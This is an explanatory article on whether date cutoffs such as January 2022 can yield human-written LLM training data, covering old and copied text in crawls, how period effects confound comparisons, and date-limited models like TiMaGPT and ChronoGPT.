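If about 24 per cent of pages in August 2026 contained text that an LLM had written or edited, about 76 per cent contained none. A collector who applied the date rule to a million pages from that snapshot would delete about 760,000 LLM-free pages to remove the 240,000 that contained LLM text. Not all of the LLM-free pages are human-written, because publishers still use templates and translation software. Some of the 240,000 are human-written pages on which an LLM edited a paragraph.

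The rule discards proportionally more LLM-free pages on prominent sites. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 11.6 per cent of pages contained AI text in their top tier of domains, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. In the bottom tier, mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, the estimate is 27.5 per cent. The rule therefore discards between seven and eight LLM-free pages for each page containing AI text in the top tier, but fewer than three in the bottom one.

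### Old text in new crawls

Some of the pages in a new crawl are much older than the crawl. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) found this in *Dated Data* while checking whether language models are as up to date as their developers claim. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity, or how poorly it predicts a text, on every version. Perplexity is usually lowest for text like the model's training data, so they took the month with the lowest average perplexity as the model's "effective cutoff" for Wikipedia.

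For several models, this month was years earlier than expected. The training data for the RedPajama models included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the models' perplexity was lowest for versions from mid-2019. To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched nearly 4 trillion tokens of training data for copies of the articles. They matched each copy to the most similar monthly version and accepted the match if the two differed by less than about a fifth of their length. In RedPajama, over 80 per cent of the Wikipedia documents they found predated 2023.

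Many of the old versions behind this figure must have come from old crawls, because RedPajama includes C4, from April 2019, and Common Crawl snapshots going back to 2019. The figure therefore can't be taken as the share of old text in a new crawl. Cheng and colleagues say that a 2023 snapshot alone contains many versions dating back to 2016, but they don't give a percentage. They couldn't have identified anything earlier, because their set of versions starts in 2016.

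Old text can get a late capture date when another website copies it. RefinedWeb excludes every page from wikipedia.org, yet a model trained only on RefinedWeb had its lowest perplexity on Wikipedia versions from around January 2020. Cheng and colleagues found that the collection included copies of Wikipedia articles from other sites. If a site copied an article in 2018 and Common Crawl first visited that site in 2023, the capture date is five years too late.

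A collector can recover such text by matching it to a dated version, as Cheng and colleagues did. It is better to keep the dated version than the copy, since up to a fifth of the copy could be new. Collectors can also use printed editions and arXiv version dates to recover other material. Most web pages first captured after the cutoff have no such record, so the collector usually has to leave them out.

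### What the remaining text lacks

A collection that ends in December 2021 contains no reports of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine two months later and none of the vocabulary that people have adopted since. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, measured an extreme case of this gap by training models only on Polish text from 1800 to 1918. His largest model needed about 3.1 more bits per byte to predict words from after 1918 than words from the period. Two modern Polish models showed no such gap. A model trained only on pre-2022 text will have a far smaller gap today, but the gap will grow every year.

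Kocur's collection also shows that access can matter as much as dates. Poland's National Library has the best periodicals from the period in its digital collection, Polona, but its server refused requests for the text when he gathered his material in the summer of 2026. His collection therefore contains nothing from Polona. Similarly, according to Cheng and colleagues, Common Crawl removed New York Times articles from recent snapshots over copyright concerns and stopped crawling the newspaper's site. When someone compares an older snapshot with a newer one, only the older one may include the newspaper.

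Common Crawl has also changed which sites it visits. In 2017 it added pages within two links of a million popular websites. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) found that the number of websites doubled that year in one collection made from its crawls and roughly tripled in two others. Sites that no crawler had reached by the cutoff are missing, however old their pages are.

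Requiring a reliable date also skews the data towards the kinds of writing that have one. For *Time Machine GPT* (2024), Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues needed text that they could assign to a year, and ended up with only news articles and Wikipedia.

### Mistaking the period for the author

These gaps confound experiments that compare a model trained on pre-2022 text with one trained on recent text to measure the effect of machine-written training text. The two collections differ in subject, vocabulary and source sites as well as authorship, and any of these differences could make one model better than the other.

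Thomas and colleagues show how large the effect of time can be. They examined three collections that begin in 2013 and found that documents grew longer over the years, while the mix of subjects and parts of speech moved steadily away from the 2013 mix. These changes began well before ChatGPT. The researchers then trained a small model, with 411 million parameters (adjustable numbers), on each year's text and tested it on every year. Let *L*(*s*, *t*) be the error on text from year *t* of a model trained on text from year *s*. The cost of training on the wrong year is

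*L*(*s*, *t*) − *L*(*t*, *t*).

Predictions worsened steadily as the gap between the training year and the test year grew. The effect was larger when a model trained on older text predicted newer text than the reverse. A model trained on text from 2019 would therefore be at a disadvantage on pages from 2025 even if chatbots did not exist. Testing on pages from 2019 would instead put a model trained on newer text at a disadvantage, and a researcher might blame the machine-written text in its training data.

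Processing can also make one period of a collection look worse than another. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) at first removed duplicates across all 96 of their Common Crawl snapshots, working from newest to oldest. This removed as much as 90 per cent of the text in the oldest snapshots, because so much of it also appeared in later ones. They trained one model on what was left of a 2013 snapshot and another on the text they had removed from it, after taking out that text's own duplicates. The model trained on the removed text did better, and the text that was left contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages. Comparing 2013 with 2023 in that version of the collection would have made the old web look like poor training material. The released version removes duplicates only within each snapshot.

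### A fair comparison

A fair comparison changes the author and keeps the period the same. Suppose, with invented scores, that researchers train four models on equal amounts of text and give them all the same test:

| Training text | From before 2022 | From 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All human-written | 40 | 43 |
| A quarter LLM-written | 39 | 42 |

Machine-written text lowers the score by one point in each period, and the newer text raises it by three. Training only the all-human model from before 2022 and the mixed model from 2025 would have shown a net gain of two points, which might have suggested that machine-written text helps.

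The left-hand column is easier to produce. The researchers train one model on a large collection captured before 2022. They train the other on the same collection after an LLM has rewritten a random quarter of the documents at the same length. Both models then learn from the same subjects, sources and quantity of text. The rewrites need checking for later facts, because a 2026 chatbot may add something that happened in 2024. The main weakness is that the rewrites may not resemble machine-written text on the web, which some publishers edit carefully and others produce as spam.

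The right-hand column requires recent text that people certainly wrote, which is hard to get in large amounts. Researchers who have to compare an old crawl with a new one can at least take pages from the same websites, keep the same balance of subjects, and use the same software to extract the text and remove duplicates. Drinkall and colleagues kept 60 per cent news and 40 per cent Wikipedia in every year's training data for this reason. Penedo and colleagues trained two models on different random samples of each version of their data and averaged the scores, so that an unlucky sample would have less effect on the result.

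It also helps to run the same comparison on two periods before ChatGPT, such as 2017 and 2021. If text from the later period does better or worse by a similar amount, LLM-written text is unlikely to be the cause of the original difference.

### Do later crawls make worse training data?

The largest test of individual Common Crawl snapshots found no obvious harm from recent text, but it ended in early 2024. For *FineWeb*, Penedo's team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, trained 192 models, two for each of the 96 snapshots. Each had 1.8 billion parameters and learned from 27 billion tokens. Some snapshots produced much worse models than others. The team checked whether the most common web addresses had changed and whether test questions had got into the training data, but found no conclusive explanation.

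The last few snapshots did well, and Hugging Face wondered whether chatbot text was helping. It counted seven words and phrases that ChatGPT often used, including "delve" and "rich tapestry". Their frequency stayed roughly level until the snapshot CC-MAIN-2023-14, from spring 2023, and then rose steeply. Hugging Face concluded that the newer text at least didn't seem to do drastic harm, but warned that this might not hold for much larger training runs.

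Thomas and colleagues later confirmed the rise by counting four of the same phrases in two collections that extend past 2022 and running a detector on both collections. The phrase counts and detector scores were flat before ChatGPT's release and climbed sharply afterwards. Neither measure shows how much of the text is LLM-written, because people also write "delve" and the researchers didn't correct the detector's scores for its errors.

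It is less clear whether the newer text does harm. Visokay and colleagues' growth rates imply that roughly 7 per cent of pages contained AI text in early 2024, when Hugging Face's tests ended, compared with 24 per cent in August 2026. The tests therefore provide little evidence about the crawls people are worried about now.

In newer work, Thomas and colleagues compared models trained on the last five years of web text with models trained on everything up to the same date, and tested both on text from the following year. The models trained on recent text usually did better on web pages and medical abstracts, but there was no clear difference on scientific papers from arXiv. However, the web pages in the latest tests presumably also contained chatbot prose, which should be easier to predict for a model that has already seen such prose. The results therefore favor recent text for a developer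 who wants a model to handle next year's web, but they are much weaker evidence that recent text teaches a model to write well.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared an unfiltered pool of Common Crawl text with several filtered versions of it. With enough computing power, models trained on the whole pool beat all the others, apparently because they could learn something useful even from poor pages. The filters removed low-quality text, so the result may not apply to fluent LLM-written pages. Still, it suggests that a developer with plenty of computing power would do better to keep three good pages and one doubtful one than to discard all four.

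### What yearly cutoffs cost

Other researchers accept strict date limits because they test forecasts, and the training text mustn't include the outcome. So they train a separate model for each year, using only text from before that year's end.

Drinkall and colleagues trained twelve such models, called TiMaGPT, for the years 2011 to 2022. Each was the size of the smallest GPT-2 and learned from 2.5 billion tokens. On two tests of common sense, they did little better than guessing:

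| Model | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 50% |
| GPT-2, smallest version | 31.1% | 62.5% |
| TiMaGPT, 2011 | 25.1% | 50.9% |
| TiMaGPT, 2022 | 25.3% | 51.5% |

Drinkall and colleagues suggest that training on news and encyclopedia articles may be the reason. TiMaGPT's average over their five tests was higher than GPT-2's only because of one test, on which all twelve models scored exactly 63.46 per cent and two comparison models scored exactly 36.54. The two figures add up to 100, so each model was probably giving the same answer to every question. Without that test, GPT-2 averages 46.5 and the 2022 model 44.9. The older and newer TiMaGPT models scored about the same, but their scores were so close to guessing that the tests could hardly have shown any benefit from newer text.

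In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), He, Lv and colleagues got better results from a wider range of sources. For each year from 1999 to 2024, they built a ChronoBERT model, which classifies text, and a ChronoGPT model, which writes it. They had only 7 billion tokens from before 2000, so they trained the first ChronoBERT on the same text about 70 times. It still beat BERT, a widely used Google model from 2018, on a standard set of language tests. ChronoGPT beat a GPT-2 model of the same size. For later years they added another 65 billion tokens.

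Both series improved noticeably in 2013, when He and colleagues began adding text from Common Crawl. They attributed the improvement to more varied data. But they measured it on text that also came from Common Crawl, so some of it may only reflect the training text becoming more like the test text.

Other developers report similar losses in performance. *TiMoE* (2025) combined models trained on text from separate periods and found that the combination did slightly worse than an ordinary GPT-2 model on eight tests. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), which trained ChronoGPT to follow instructions, acknowledges that date limits necessarily make a model weaker than current ones. BERT and GPT-2 are old and small, so matching them doesn't mean a date-limited model can compete with a chatbot from 2026.

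There doesn't seem to be an inexpensive alternative to training from scratch. Drinkall and colleagues used what was then the usual method of making a model of an earlier year, training their 2022 model further on a billion tokens of older text. The resulting model still recognised the names of national leaders who took office well after the year it was meant to represent. A developer who further trains a current model on pre-2022 writing should likewise expect it to keep much of what it learned from machine-written text.

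A date is enough for these researchers because a model trained only on text that existed by the end of 2010 can't have learned what happened in 2011, whether a person or a spam program wrote that text. The 2024 ChronoGPT may have been trained on plenty of chatbot text and still have met its cutoff. A strict yearly cutoff therefore doesn't guarantee human-only training data, which also requires the scarcity premise.

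### Three uses

An experiment on human-only training should use the 1 January 2022 cutoff and leave out known sources of older machine-written text. Researchers who want recent writing too can commission it or get it from people who can account for how they wrote it.

People who test detectors can use the stricter 2019 cutoff, but they also need recent human writing, preferably done under supervision or with a saved history of drafts. If all the human examples date from before 2019 and all the LLM examples from 2026, a detector can score well by recognising the period. It might then flag a student who writes about recent events in current English.

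General pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of text, seldom needs a cutoff. A developer can keep the recent text, label every document with its capture date, and remove spam and duplicates. The best mixture of old and new text depends on the subject, so it helps to test a few mixtures on recent text. Thomas and colleagues nearly always chose correctly between recent and cumulative training data when they used web text from the latest available year to decide, but only 51 per cent of the time when they used five-year-old web text.

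Signed records of origin may help with later text in all three cases. A publisher attaches a cryptographically signed statement about how it produced a file, and anyone can then check who signed the statement and whether the file has changed since. The signature can't prove that the statement is true. A publisher can sign a chatbot's article as a journalist's work, either dishonestly or because it doesn't know how its authors work.

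| Use | Cutoff | Acceptable date evidence | What to add for later text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment on human-only training | 1 January 2022 | Capture time of the copy that supplied the text, or a dated version from a site such as arXiv | Work by known authors who can account for how they wrote it, as a separate group |
| Human examples for testing a detector | 1 January 2019 | The same, checked for every document | Recent writing done under supervision or with saved drafts, on the same subjects as the LLM examples |
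| General pretraining | None | Capture date, kept as a label | Ordinary recent crawls, with more weight on publishers whose signed records have proved reliable |
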